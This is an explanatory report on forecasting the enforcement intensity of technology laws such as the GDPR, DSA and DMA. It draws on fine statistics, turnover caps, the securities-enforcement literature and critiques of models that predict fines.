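# Predicting how strongly new technology laws will be enforced, from their text and context

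## What does it mean to predict how strongly a law will be enforced?

Enforcement forecasting means estimating, around the time a law passes, how often, how soon and how severely officials will act under it. Companies want the estimate to decide how much to spend on compliance, regulators want it to plan their work, and the public has an interest in whether a new right will have any practical effect. Enforcement of technology laws is both tempting and hard to forecast because many of them carry very large maximum fines and have no track record.

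Most of the useful evidence comes from laws that have had some years to build a record:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's privacy law, which national regulators called data protection authorities have enforced since 25 May 2018.
- The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets EU rules on illegal content and user safety for online platforms.
- The Digital Markets Act (DMA) places competition duties on the largest platforms in the EU.
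- The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a US federal law of 1998, requires parental consent before websites collect data from children under 13.
- The Biometric Information Privacy Act, an Illinois law of 2008, requires consent before companies collect fingerprints or face scans, and lets the people affected sue.
- The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, lets Californians see and delete the data that companies hold on them, and stop its sale.

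### What to measure

Enforcement intensity is how much officials enforce a law, measured by the number, size, speed and targets of their actions relative to the activity the law covers. For example, twenty fines a year is a lot under a law that binds fifty companies, but very few under one that binds every employer in Europe.

Five measures are in common use:

- The number of cases, which may mean investigations, decisions or fines.
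- The total and the median fine. A few giant penalties can make up nearly all of a total, while the median shows what an ordinary offender pays.
- The share of complaints, or of all cases, that end in a fine.
- The first-penalty lag, meaning the time from the day officials can first enforce a law to the first public monetary penalty under it.
- Orders other than fines. Under the GDPR there are nine kinds, which the EDPB (2023), the board on which Europe's data protection authorities sit, sets out in its evaluation of the law. They run from warnings and reprimands to bans on using data.

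A forecast needs a defined measure and period, because enforcement can change quickly. *SoK* (2023), a research review of how data rights work in practice, cites a finding that authorities fined five times as often between May 2019 and March 2020 as in the GDPR's first year. A forecast for a new law also has to be made before regulators have issued any decisions under it. *Predicting the Amount of GDPR Fines* (2020) examined whether machine learning could predict the size of a fine from the text and metadata of the published decision. That is a narrower problem, because by then a regulator has already found a breach and chosen to fine. Someone reading a new law has to predict whether there will be any decisions at all.

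### One law, several rankings

The GDPR offers the clearest example of these measures giving different results, because thirty countries apply the same text. The EDPB's *Clarity in action* (2026), its annual report for 2025, lists the number and value of the fines that each country's authorities imposed that year. These add up to 2,161 fines worth €1,160,958,216, though the report's running text gives a slightly lower total of €1,145,760,374. The table below compares four countries' figures from that list with the share of their cases that ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, as calculated in noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025). noyb is a privacy campaign group that brings many GDPR complaints itself.

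| Country | Fines, 2025 | Total, 2025 | Average fine, 2025 | Cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 542 | €468,953 | €865 | 6.84% |
| France | 84 | €486,854,500 | €5.8 million | 0.10% |
| Ireland | 4 | €530,773,000 | €132.7 million | 0.26% |
| Netherlands | 4 | €1,205,000 | €301,250 | 0.03% |

How strict a country's enforcement looks depends on whether strictness is measured by the number of fines or their total amount, and people who call a country "strict" usually don't say which they mean. Slovakia imposed a quarter of all the fines in Europe but accounted for 0.04% of the money, while Ireland and France together imposed 4% of the fines and accounted for 88% of the money. Ireland and the Netherlands imposed the same number of fines, but the total amounts differ 440-fold.

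Measures of enforcement can also move in opposite directions over time. Spain's authority received 15,128 complaints in 2022 and issued 378 fines, according to noyb, or 2.5 fines per hundred complaints. In 2025 it received 30,931 complaints, according to ECIJA's *Cyber monday flash* (2026), and issued 324 fines, according to the EDPB, or about one per hundred. Yet ECIJA, a law firm, describes Spanish sanctions as soaring in 2025, with a higher average fine than the year before. Fines per complaint fell partly because many of the 2025 complaints will not be decided until later.

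Enforcement speed is just as hard to measure. The Irish authority's median time from receiving a complaint to closing it is three months, among the shortest in the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). But noyb's own cases have dragged on for years. The median can be short even when the slowest cases take years, and those are often the ones against the largest companies.

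### The 1.3% figure

The best-known figure on GDPR enforcement is that only 1.3% of cases end in a fine. noyb calculated it by dividing the number of fines from 2018 to 2023 by the number of cases, counting both complaints and investigations that authorities opened on their own initiative. The Commission's report gives more than 6,680 fines, more than 100,000 complaints a year and more than 20,000 own-initiative investigations, which comes to about 1.2% over five and a half years. This rough check supports noyb's arithmetic, but it is less clear what the figure means.

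The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a case. Slovakia's 6.84% is 234 fines divided by the total of 3,242 complaints and 178 own-initiative investigations, as the Slovak authority reported for the EDPB's *Report on the application of the GDPR under Article 97* (2023). But that authority counts a complaint only if it is signed, identifies the rights at stake and comes with evidence. The Dutch authority counted complaints much more broadly. For an earlier round, the EDPB's *Evaluation of the GDPR under Article 97*, it reported 37,275 complaints between May 2018 and November 2019, of which only 11,758 came from people alleging misuse of their own data. It imposed four fines in that period, which is 0.01% of the broad count and 0.03% of the narrow one. In 2022, the Dutch authority regarded about 10,000 of some 12,500 complaints as "tips", according to *Annual report 2022*, a summary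 by the law firm Houthoff. Correcting for this might raise the Dutch share three- to fivefold, but most of the gap with Slovakia would remain because it is more than two-hundredfold.

Several complaints can also concern the same breach by the same company, as noyb (2023) conceded in a paper on the Netherlands, so one fine may settle many of them.

The other difficulty is that a case can end in something other than a fine. By the Commission's count, authorities have closed over 20,000 complaints through amicable settlement, all of which count as cases without a penalty in the 1.3% figure. Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against 'Big Tech', says Irish association* (2023) reported that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties looked at final decisions in cross-border cases from 2018 to 2022 and found that 64% were reprimands and only 28 were fines. The Council meant this as criticism, but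 it also shows that a count of fines misses most of what authorities decide.

National law also limits some authorities' power to impose fines. In Denmark, only the courts can impose them. Slovenia's authority imposed no fines under the GDPR until the country passed its implementing law in 2023, and the Czech authority cannot fine public bodies.

Dutch enforcement also looks low when orders are counted. In 2022, German authorities took 3,261 decisions that used their corrective powers, and the Dutch authority took 17. The Netherlands is low on nearly every available measure, so "low enforcement intensity" is a fair description. Slovakia is harder to place because it is high on the number and share of fines but very low on the amount fined, and its authority told the EDPB that it keeps no statistics on other orders.

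### Many actions never become public

Forecasters usually check their predictions against public trackers and press releases, which miss many fines. The EDPB's table lists 2,161 fines for 2025, but *Informe de Sanciones en RGPD* (2026), from the Spanish information-security association ISMS Forum, counts 526 sanction decisions across Europe. apd.cat's *Europe imposed more than 330 sanctions for data protection in 2025* (2026) gives an even lower count, yet its total of nearly €1.15 billion almost matches the EDPB's. The three sources may use slightly different definitions, but the most likely explanation is that small fines go unannounced. Slovakia, Romania and Slovenia alone imposed 724 fines in 2025, worth about €1.1 million altogether, so a tracker could miss all of them and still come within a tenth of a percent of the European total.

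The same gap affects the first-penalty lag. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), a study of website traffic, dated each country's first enforcement action from a public tracker and press releases. It lists six countries with a first action in 2018. Slovakia is not among them, although its authority reported 19 fines for that year. Some of those fines may have rested on the older law. Even so, a lag measured from public records is an upper limit on the true one, because the records may omit earlier penalties.

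Some published fines are also later reduced or cancelled. *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, a commentary by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that companies have appealed against some of the fines in the EDPB's table.

### Few cases: weak regulator or obedient companies?

Even in perfect records, a low count of enforcement actions could mean either that the regulator is failing to catch offenders or that there are few offenders to catch.

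Two hypothetical laws, A and B, each cover 10,000 companies. The number of fines under each law in a year is the number of companies multiplied by the share that break the law, the share of offenders the regulator detects, and the share of detected offenders it fines.

| | Law A | Law B |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share breaking the law | 40% | 2% |
| Offenders | 4,000 | 200 |
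| Share of offenders detected | 1% | 20% |
| Cases | 40 | 40 |
| Share of cases ending in a fine | 50% | 50% |
| Fines | 20 | 20 |
| An offender's chance of a fine | 0.5% | 10% |

The numbers a regulator would normally publish are all the same under both laws: 40 cases, 20 fines, and half of the cases ending in a fine. But an offender under Law B is twenty times as likely to be fined. If the average fine is €50,000, the expected cost of breaking the law is €250 a year under Law A and €5,000 under Law B.

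If both regulators now double their detection rates and companies under Law A do not react, fines under Law A rise from 20 to 40. Companies under Law B might well notice the change. If the share of them that offends then halves to 1%, there are 100 offenders, 40 detections and 20 fines, the same number of fines as before, even though the regulator detects offenders at twice the rate. A flat count of fines is therefore poor evidence of whether enforcement has become stronger or weaker.

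Telling the two laws apart requires information from outside the enforcement record. An inspector who checked 200 companies at random would expect to find about 80 offenders under Law A and 4 under Law B. Regulators seldom draw such samples, and the cases they do open are a poor substitute because they come from complaints or suspicion. In 2019 the Dutch authority received 27,871 complaints, investigated 138 cases and found a breach in 25, according to Out-Law News' *Complaints trigger 25 Dutch GDPR enforcement cases* (2020). Those numbers don't show what proportion of Dutch companies break the GDPR.

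Most GDPR enforcement starts with a complaint (complaint-driven enforcement) rather than with the regulator looking for breaches (proactive enforcement). That weakens noyb's comparison of Spain's 378 privacy fines in 2022 with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued there that year. Speed cameras need no complaint and catch most of the offenders who pass them, so some of the gap comes from detection, not from reluctance to punish. The comparison still fairly illustrates how little detection privacy law gets. Several authorities explained the low share of fines by telling the Commission that most of the complaints they receive are trivial or unfounded. They have an interest in that explanation, just as noyb has in the opposite one, and the totals don't show which is right.

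Other indicators are ambiguous in the same way. Reports of data breaches rose 22% in 2025, to 443 a day, while total fines stayed at around €1.2 billion, according to a survey by the law firm DLA Piper, summarised in Digital Watch's *GDPR violation reports surge across Europe in 2025, study finds* (2026). Companies may be suffering more breaches or reporting more of them. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, reviewed research from 1995 to 2022 and concluded that the statistics in official reviews are usually partial and give limited insight into how the law works. It is possible to predict how many fines a regulator will publish, but success at this is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict how well a law will work.

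### Text signals and context signals

The clues available when a law passes fall into two groups. A text signal is a feature of the law as written. A context signal is a feature of its surroundings. The signals worth testing against the record are these:

| Signal | Kind | What a forecaster looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty cap | Text | The largest fine the law allows, often a share of a company's worldwide yearly turnover |
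| Who may bring a case | Text | One regulator, several, or also the people affected, through a private right of action |
| Purpose and ancestry | Text | The aim the legislature stated, and the older law it copied |
| Timetable | Text | Start dates and grace periods |
| Staff and budget | Context | What the regulator has to work with |
| Statements and leadership | Context | Announced priorities, and who is in charge |
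| Political support | Context | Whether the government of the day wants the law enforced |

Neither kind of signal replaces the base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. The natural procedure is to start from the base rate and use the signals to adjust the estimate. Even a base rate can fail, as when the Slovak authority imposed at most 54 fines a year from 2018 to 2023 and then 542 in 2025.

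The GDPR shows how much enforcement can depend on context. Its text is the same in Slovakia and the Netherlands, so the text alone cannot explain why the Slovak authority fines in 6.84% of cases and the Dutch authority in 0.03%. The text does affect which countries impose the most in fines, but only in combination with where companies are based. The GDPR gives a company's cross-border cases to one lead authority, usually in the country of its European headquarters, and most of the big American technology companies have theirs in Ireland. A reader of the regulation in 2018 who didn't know where the companies were based could not have worked out that Ireland, with about five million people, would impose the largest total.

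A single provision can also suggest both weaker and stronger enforcement. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal introduction drafted before the first GDPR fines, expected authorities to put less effort into enforcement because the regulation gave them many new tasks. It also noted that authorities could now share information and investigate together, and compared this with the joint cases brought by American state attorneys general, which companies have learned to fear.

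## Do higher maximum penalties bring larger fines?

Higher maximum penalties make larger fines possible. The biggest GDPR fines, for example, would have been impossible under the laws that the GDPR replaced. But regulators usually set fines far below the maximum, and the gap varies so much from case to case that the maximum alone gives a poor estimate of a fine.

### How turnover caps work

EU technology laws set the cap as a share of a company's worldwide annual turnover, meaning its total sales and not its profit.

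| Law | Cap | Typical breaches |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, lower tier | €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher | Failing to keep records, report a data breach or assess risks |
| GDPR, upper tier | €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher | Breaking the basic principles of data use, ignoring people's rights, sending data abroad illegally |
| DSA | 6% of turnover | Failing to assess and reduce the risks of a large platform |
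| DMA | 10% of turnover, or 20% for repeat offenders | Breaking the competition duties of the largest platforms |

The GDPR's percentage caps only matter for companies with turnover above €500 million, the point at which 4% equals €20 million and 2% equals €10 million. Below that level, the cap is the same fixed sum for every company, so a firm with a turnover of €5 million faces a theoretical maximum fine of four times its yearly turnover. Most European companies are below that level, so the cap doesn't help predict how their fines will differ.

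The DSA percentage matters mainly to very large companies. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission enforces the law against platforms and search engines that reach 10% of the EU's population each month, and national authorities deal with the rest. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of these services in August 2026.

These caps are only upper limits. The GDPR requires fines to be proportionate to the seriousness of the breach, and the DSA requires them to be proportionate to the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the infringement (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

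In 2023 the EDPB adopted guidelines that set the starting point for a GDPR fine as a percentage of the cap: up to 10% for a minor breach, 10% to 20% for a moderate one, and 20% to 100% for a serious one. Authorities then adjust the sum for the company's size and conduct. A higher cap should therefore raise fines, all else being equal. But under the same cap, the starting point can differ more than tenfold depending on whether the authority classes the breach as minor or serious.

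### Penalties that multiply on paper

Some American laws instead set an amount per person or per violation, so the theoretical total can be enormous. *The European Union general data protection regulation*, a legal introduction by Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, gives an example from the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on credit records. The credit bureau Equifax failed to secure about 140 million records. The introduction multiplies that number by the Act's minimum damages and arrives at a 12-figure sum, or at least $100 billion.

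That sum looks too high to be the minimum. The Act allows $100 to $1,000 per person for a wilful breach, or $14 billion to $140 billion in total, but the largest award identified under it was $18 million, which a court later reduced. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the Federal Trade Commission and other American authorities. That was about $4 for each person affected, or 4% of the $14 billion minimum.

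Per-person penalties produce such totals because the number of people affected has no connection with what a company can pay or what a court will consider fair. Turnover caps avoid the ability-to-pay problem because they grow with the company's sales. Under the GDPR, the total fine for linked breaches also may not exceed the maximum for the most serious one. Some early forecasts therefore produced meaningless figures by multiplying the 4% cap by the number of breaches.

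### How much of the cap regulators have used

The share of the cap that a regulator has used is the fine divided by the product of the cap rate and the company's turnover in the year before the decision.

In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion, still the largest GDPR fine, for sending European users' data to the United States. The cap was 4% of Meta's 2022 revenue of $116.6 billion (about €111 billion), or €4.4 billion, so the fine was about 27% of the maximum.

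The table below repeats the calculation for two GDPR fines from 2026 and the first two DMA fines. The revenue figures are the companies' own, converted at the average exchange rate for the year, so the shares are approximate.

| Fine | Amount | Turnover the year before | Cap | Share of cap used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, GDPR, 2023 | €1.2 billion | €111 billion | €4.4 billion | 27% |
| Uber, GDPR, 2026 | €825 million | €46 billion | €1.8 billion | 45% |
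| Google, GDPR, 2026 | €403 million | €356 billion | €14.3 billion | 3% |
| Apple, DMA, 2025 | €500 million | €361 billion | €36 billion | 1.4% |
| Meta, DMA, 2025 | €200 million | €152 billion | €15 billion | 1.3% |

Authorities announced the Uber and Google fines about a month apart under the same law. Google's cap was nearly eight times as high as Uber's, but its fine was half the size, so a forecaster could not have used the cap or the size of the company to predict which fine would be larger. The Dutch authority fined Uber because its software suspended drivers' accounts, and with them their income, without a human decision, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls it the second-largest penalty ever under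 European privacy law. Google's fine, which the Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) announced on 21 September, was for the unlawful and poorly explained use of location data between May 2018 and February 2020.

Ireland had proposed no fine in the case where Meta was eventually fined 27% of the legal maximum. Other national authorities objected, and the EDPB ordered Ireland to impose a fine, starting from between 20% and 100% of that maximum. The cap helped to set the amount, but only after other regulators had overruled Ireland.

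The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, is harder to compare with the maximum of 6% of turnover. X was privately held and published no accounts, and outside estimates put its revenue in the low billions of dollars. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €2 billion would be €120 million. The fine may therefore have been close to the maximum if only X's turnover counted, but it was well below if the turnover of its owner's other companies counted too.

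The Commission fined the Chinese shopping platforms AliExpress and Temu less than a tenth of the cap each, based on the turnover of their parent groups, Alibaba and PDD. It fined AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products, the largest DSA fine up to then (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). It fined Temu €200 million, and Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports that the Commission has since approved Temu's plan to fix the problems.

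The three laws show no sign that a higher cap brings a larger fine. The DMA has the highest cap, but its first two fines were the smallest known as a share of the cap. However, authorities had been enforcing the GDPR for five years before the Meta fine, while the DMA decisions were the first under that law. Regulators may be cautious with a new law and fine more heavily once courts have upheld their reasoning.

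### Fines that companies have not paid

Companies have also paid only a small part of the fines announced in Ireland. *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the Irish authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and that companies have paid barely €20 million, less than 0.5%. Nearly all of Meta's €1.2 billion fine must therefore still be unpaid. Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, so Google's €403 million fine may take years to arrive.

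Uber has appealed its fine, and no court has given a final ruling. Three earlier Dutch fines are also unresolved (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). Apple challenged its DMA fine in the EU's General Court in July 2025. In Ireland, the amount imposed in fines is more than 200 times the amount paid. A forecaster should therefore decide in advance whether to predict fines imposed or fines paid.

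### A few large fines make up most of the total

Two law firms publish running totals of GDPR fines:

- CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) counts 2,685 fines with complete information up to 1 March 2026, worth about €6.11 billion.
- DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) gives €7.1 billion up to January 2026. It includes the United Kingdom, and its French figure mixes in some fines under other privacy rules.

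Much of the gap between the totals may come from one fine, the €746 million that Luxembourg's authority imposed on Amazon in 2021. A court upheld the fine in March 2025, and DLA Piper counts it. But CMS reports that Luxembourg's Administrative Court set it aside in March 2026 and sent the case back to the authority. CMS's total grew by only €488 million in its latest year, while DLA Piper puts fines over nearly the same period at about €1.2 billion. Removing the Amazon fine from CMS's total would account for roughly that €700 million difference.

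The same ruling changes the country ranking. Luxembourg is third in DLA Piper's table with €746.56 million, behind Ireland (€4.04 billion) and France (€1.1 billion). Without the Amazon fine, about half a million euros would remain from almost eight years of enforcement.

CMS gives an average fine of €2.28 million and warns that a few very large fines distort it. Without Meta's €1.2 billion fine, which is a fifth of the total, the average falls to €1.83 million. The average is also too high because CMS, like other public trackers, misses many small fines. The authorities' own figures for 2025 give an average of about €537,000.

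Most offenders pay far less than the average fine, which is in the millions. In an early sample of decisions, most fines fell between about €400 and €163,000. An ordinary company would therefore overestimate the fine it risks if it judged by the 4% cap, or even by the average.

### An early attempt to explain the amounts

That sample comes from *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2020), in which Ruohonen and Hjerppe, two computer scientists at the University of Turku, tried to explain and predict GDPR fines statistically. In September 2020 they took 294 decisions from a law firm's online archive, about 73% of the cases it held. They left out cases without an official document and machine-translated the rest into English.

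They first used regression, a method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome, in this case the logarithm of the fine. Taking logarithms keeps the few largest fines from dominating the result when amounts run from a few hundred euros to several million. Adding 1 to the logarithm means multiplying the fine by about 2.7.

The study compared two models:

- One used only the GDPR articles that each decision cited. Its adjusted R², the share of the variation in fines that a model accounts for after a correction for the number of factors, was 0.14.
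- The other added the country, the year and the offender's sector. Its adjusted R² was 0.51.

The paper's text labels both figures "unrestricted", but the comparison makes sense only if 0.14 is from the model with the articles alone.

This is also a partial test of the cap, because the articles a company breaks determine whether the 2% or the 4% tier applies. The articles, and so roughly the tier, explained little of the variation in fines. The country and year explained much more, and the sector made no significant difference. But the data did not include turnover, so the study could not test whether fines rise with a company's own cap.

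The choice of GDPR article may have affected fines more than Ruohonen and Hjerppe thought. Their earlier paper, *Predicting the Amount of GDPR Fines*, used 154 decisions and estimated a coefficient of 1.52 for the article on data security. They read this as fines "about 1.5%" higher, but because the fines are on a logarithmic scale, it means fines about 4.6 times as high. Both papers describe the variation between articles as insubstantial because most coefficients lie between −5 and 5, but a coefficient of 5 would mean a fine 148 times as high. Many of these estimates are too uncertain to rely on, but they do not show that the choice of article has little effect.

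#### Was the average error really under ten euros?

The prediction test used 80% of the decisions to train models and the other 20% to compare predicted fines with actual ones. The models used either facts about the case, such as the country and the legal articles involved, or the words of the decision. Single words gave the best predictions. The paper concludes that "the average error is less than ten euros."

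That cannot be right for fines that run into the millions. The reported errors are below *e*², which is about 7.4, and the authors appear to have treated this as an amount in euros. An error on a logarithmic scale is a ratio. An error of 2 means that the prediction is too high or too low by a factor of 7.4:

| Actual fine | Prediction if too low by 2 | Prediction if too high by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | €135 | €7,400 |
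| €10,000 | €1,350 | €74,000 |
| €1,000,000 | €135,000 | €7,400,000 |

The earlier paper correctly reports its lowest errors as 1.3 to 1.5 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of roughly four. Its models also badly underestimated the one €5 million fine in the test.

Predictions that are off by a factor of four may be little better than a guess. Most of the fines lay between 6 and 12 on the logarithmic scale. If they were spread evenly over that range, someone who always guessed 9, or about €8,100, would be off by 1.5 on average. The few very large fines would make this guess somewhat worse, but the models have no obvious advantage over it.

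#### Why the study cannot forecast enforcement

Even an accurate version of this model would be of limited use when a law passes, because it learned only from cases that had ended in a fine. A model that depends on the year of the decision also has no estimate for future years. The study tested the models on randomly drawn decisions rather than decisions from a later period, so it did not measure how well they would predict future decisions.

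Ruohonen and Hjerppe warned that their predictions would be "inaccurate at best and haphazard at worst" if fines reached the billions. Meta received a fine of that size less than three years later.

Uber's fine shows another limit. It rests mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions about people. None of the 294 decisions cited that article, so a model trained on them could not have estimated its effect. *The European Union general data protection regulation* also predicted that Article 22 would see little use, because its predecessor in the older law had been a "dead letter". The cap for breaching Article 22 was 4% from the start, but the article became the basis for one of the largest fines under the law only after eight years.

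### When the cap is informative

A maximum penalty predicts fines best when it is lower than what regulators would otherwise impose. Under the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, each country set its own maximum, and in some it was only a couple of thousand euros. The French authority fined Facebook €150,000 in 2017, the most it could impose. Forecasters could have predicted small fines under the directive from these caps alone.

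Raising the cap removed this limit. *The European Union general data protection regulation* calculated that the same €150,000 fine could, in theory, become €800 million to €1.6 billion under the GDPR. The paper predicted that the first fines would fall far short of nine figures and that building up the cases needed for larger ones might take decades. It was right about the first fines, but the larger ones came sooner, against Amazon in 2021 and Meta in 2023. The theoretical range was a fair guide to the largest fine against the same company, but a very poor guide to nearly all the others.

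The cap also limits which companies can receive the largest fines. Big technology companies received nine of the ten largest GDPR fines in DLA Piper's survey, partly because a €500 million fine is legal only against a company with a turnover of at least €12.5 billion.

High maximum fines also attract companies' attention. Much of the GDPR repeated rules from the 1995 Directive, which companies had often ignored. *The European Union general data protection regulation* describes boards discussing privacy and companies revising their data practices, and attributes these changes largely to the new fines. But this is not a reason to predict more fines, because when more companies obey, there are fewer offenders to catch.

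The maximum penalty does not indicate how often or how severely a regulator will act. In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority set a fine of €2.7 million for a credit reference agency that had objected to an earlier decision, according to DLA Piper. In August 2026 it fined Uber about 300 times that amount under the same GDPR cap of 4% of turnover.

On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. With a yearly revenue of about $200 billion, Meta could in theory be fined more than €10 billion under the DSA. Judging by the Commission's fines against X, Temu and AliExpress, which ranged from €120 million to €550 million, a fine in the hundreds of millions seems much more likely, if the Commission confirms its finding at all.

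## Do staff and budgets predict enforcement better than legal powers?

Staff and budgets show what a regulator can do, which legal powers alone do not, but they are a poor guide to how many cases it will bring. National authorities have much the same powers under the GDPR but use them very differently. At least one has received much more money without imposing more fines.

The main academic dispute on the question comes from securities law, the rules on selling and trading shares and bonds.

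### Scoring regulators by their powers

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006), in *What Works in Securities Laws?*, asked one lawyer in each of 49 countries to answer a questionnaire about the rules for selling new shares to the public. From the answers they calculated a public enforcement index, a score between 0 and 1 that averages five parts:

- The regulator's independence, and whether it supervises only the stock market or banks as well.
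- Its power to make rules without another authority's approval.
- Its power to demand documents and testimony.
- Its power to order companies, share sellers and accountants to stop or correct a breach.
- Criminal penalties for misleading investors.

The United States scored 0.90, with full marks on four parts and half marks on criminal penalties, while Japan scored zero.

La Porta and colleagues then used regression to compare the scores with seven measures of stock market development. Public enforcement had a statistically significant link with only two of them, the value of shares held by small investors and the money companies raised when they first sold shares to the public. Moving from roughly the Dutch public enforcement score to the American one was associated with a stock market larger by about 15% of GDP. A similar step in disclosure rules, which make companies publish information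 about themselves, was associated with an increase of 27% of GDP.

When the regressions also included disclosure rules and investors' rights to sue, public enforcement was no longer significant for any measure. The paper concludes that public enforcement plays "a modest role at best", and the World Bank gave governments similar advice. But the questionnaire covered only regulators' legal powers, not how many staff they had or how often they used those powers.

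### Counting people and money

Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, objected that a legal power means little if the regulator cannot or does not use it. Many regulators that can refer cases to criminal prosecutors, for example, never do. Jackson and Roe replaced the index of legal powers with two measures of resources, the securities regulator's staff per million inhabitants and its budget per billion dollars of GDP. Canada had nearly 39 staff per million people, and Spain had just over eight.

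A country can rank very differently on legal powers than on resources. France scored 0.77 for its powers, well above average, but its budget was $28,900 per billion dollars of GDP, about a third of the average. The Netherlands was slightly below average on powers but well above average on resources.

Jackson and Roe repeated the earlier regressions with measures of both resources and formal powers, using four indicators of stock market size. Resources were significant in 14 of 16 tests and formal powers in 3 of 12. A budget $108,600 higher per billion dollars of GDP was associated with a stock market almost twice as large, but an increase of that size would more than double the average budget, which was about $90,000 per billion.

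The result depends partly on a few unusual countries. Hong Kong has a very large stock market and a very well-funded regulator. Nigeria's budget figure, relative to GDP, was four times the American one, and Jackson and Roe suggest that a misplaced decimal point may be the reason. When they reduced the influence of extreme values, resources remained significant in 71% of the tests under one method and 50% under another. When they excluded only Nigeria, resources were significant in nearly all the tests.

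### A large stock market is not the same as strict enforcement

Both studies measured the size of stock markets, so neither shows that powers or resources predict enforcement. Jackson and Roe considered counting cases, fines and convictions but decided against it because many countries did not publish the numbers, and because a regulator so well funded that nobody dared to break its rules would bring few cases. Some regulators, such as Japan's, also prefer informal guidance to formal penalties.

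Their paper cites earlier research by Jackson, who found that the United States and the United Kingdom spent similar amounts on securities regulation, but American regulators imposed more public sanctions. A forecaster who knew only the two budgets would have predicted similar enforcement.

Causation may also run the other way, because a country with a large stock market may simply be more willing to pay for a large regulator. One reader of the paper compared securities regulators with vehicle registration offices, which hire more clerks when more people drive, though the clerks don't cause the driving. Jackson and Roe replied that people might well drive less if cars had no number plates and theft was rampant, so the influence could run both ways. They also noted that Congress cut the funding of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when the stock market did well in the 1990s,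 and raised it after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. If budgets simply followed the size of the market, SEC funding should have risen in the 1990s and fallen after Enron.

The dates in the two studies do not help settle this. Jackson and Roe's resource figures are for 2005, while most of their market figures are for 2004. La Porta and colleagues described the law as of December 2000 and used market data from 1996 to 2000. A forecast needs a predictor measured before the outcome, and neither study tested one.

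Later research may have settled the direction of cause for ordinary stock markets. *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post in which Jackson and the law professor Jeffery Zhang summarise their review of the debate, reports that better data show that enforcement affects markets, not the reverse. Jackson is not a neutral judge of that debate. The review's conclusions about cryptocurrencies are much less certain, because a fall in prices after enforcement might mean harm to legitimate business or just less room for fraud. Results from long-established stock markets may therefore not apply to new technologies.

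### What happened when the SEC's budget rose

Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann (2014), in *Public Enforcement of Securities Market Rules*, came closer to the forecasting question because they counted enforcement actions. They collected the SEC's budget and its yearly numbers of investigations, injunctions (court orders to stop a breach) and administrative proceedings (cases before the agency's own judges) from the late 1940s to 2010. Studying one regulator over six decades avoids differences in how regulators work across countries.

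They used vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each series from recent values of all the series, here from the previous two years. If past budgets improve the prediction of injunctions, economists say budgets "Granger-cause" injunctions. Despite the name, this tests whether one series helps to predict another, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

Past budgets did improve the predictions. The table shows what followed a budget increase of typical size above the long-term trend.

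| Measure | Change after a budget increase |
|---|---|
| Investigations | Higher for about two years, then lower |
| Injunctions | 11% lower within five years, 14% within ten |
| Injunctions and administrative proceedings together | 9% lower within five years, 13% within ten |

More money was therefore followed by fewer cases. Lohse and colleagues attribute this to companies breaking the rules less often because they expected the SEC to catch them. This is the same pattern as in the hypothetical Law B, where a higher detection rate halved the number of offenders.

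Other explanations are possible. The authors also infer that the SEC used the money to investigate more thoroughly, and an agency that spends longer on each case may bring fewer of them. Budgets also tend to rise after scandals, and the cases from a scandal would taper off in the following years even if the extra money had no effect. The results held when the authors left out the years after 1999, which include the Enron scandal, but the evidence was weaker.

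The budget also accounted for only 11% of the variation in injunctions, and 5% to 6% of the variation in injunctions and administrative proceedings combined. Even if the compliance explanation is right, the SEC's budget alone would have been a poor predictor of its caseload.

### Privacy regulators with strict plans and little money

Sivan-Sevilla's *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR* compares how data protection authorities planned to enforce the law with what they did. Seventeen national authorities and Hamburg's answered a survey. Four questions covered how widely they looked for breaches, such as whether they opened investigations without a complaint. Another four covered how harshly they treated offenders, such as whether companies got a second chance before a fine.

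For 15 of the authorities, the study compared these answers with two measures of enforcement in 2019 and 2020, the number of investigations relative to complaints and the share of enforcement decisions that were fines.

Eighteen cases are too few for most statistical methods, so the study used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis. Each authority gets a score between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs to a group, such as authorities with many technical experts. An authority with six experts scores 0.5, one with fewer than two scores near 0, and one with more than twelve scores near 1. The method then identifies combinations of features that nearly always occur with a given result. A feature is sufficient if the result appears wherever the feature does, and necessary if the result never appears without it.

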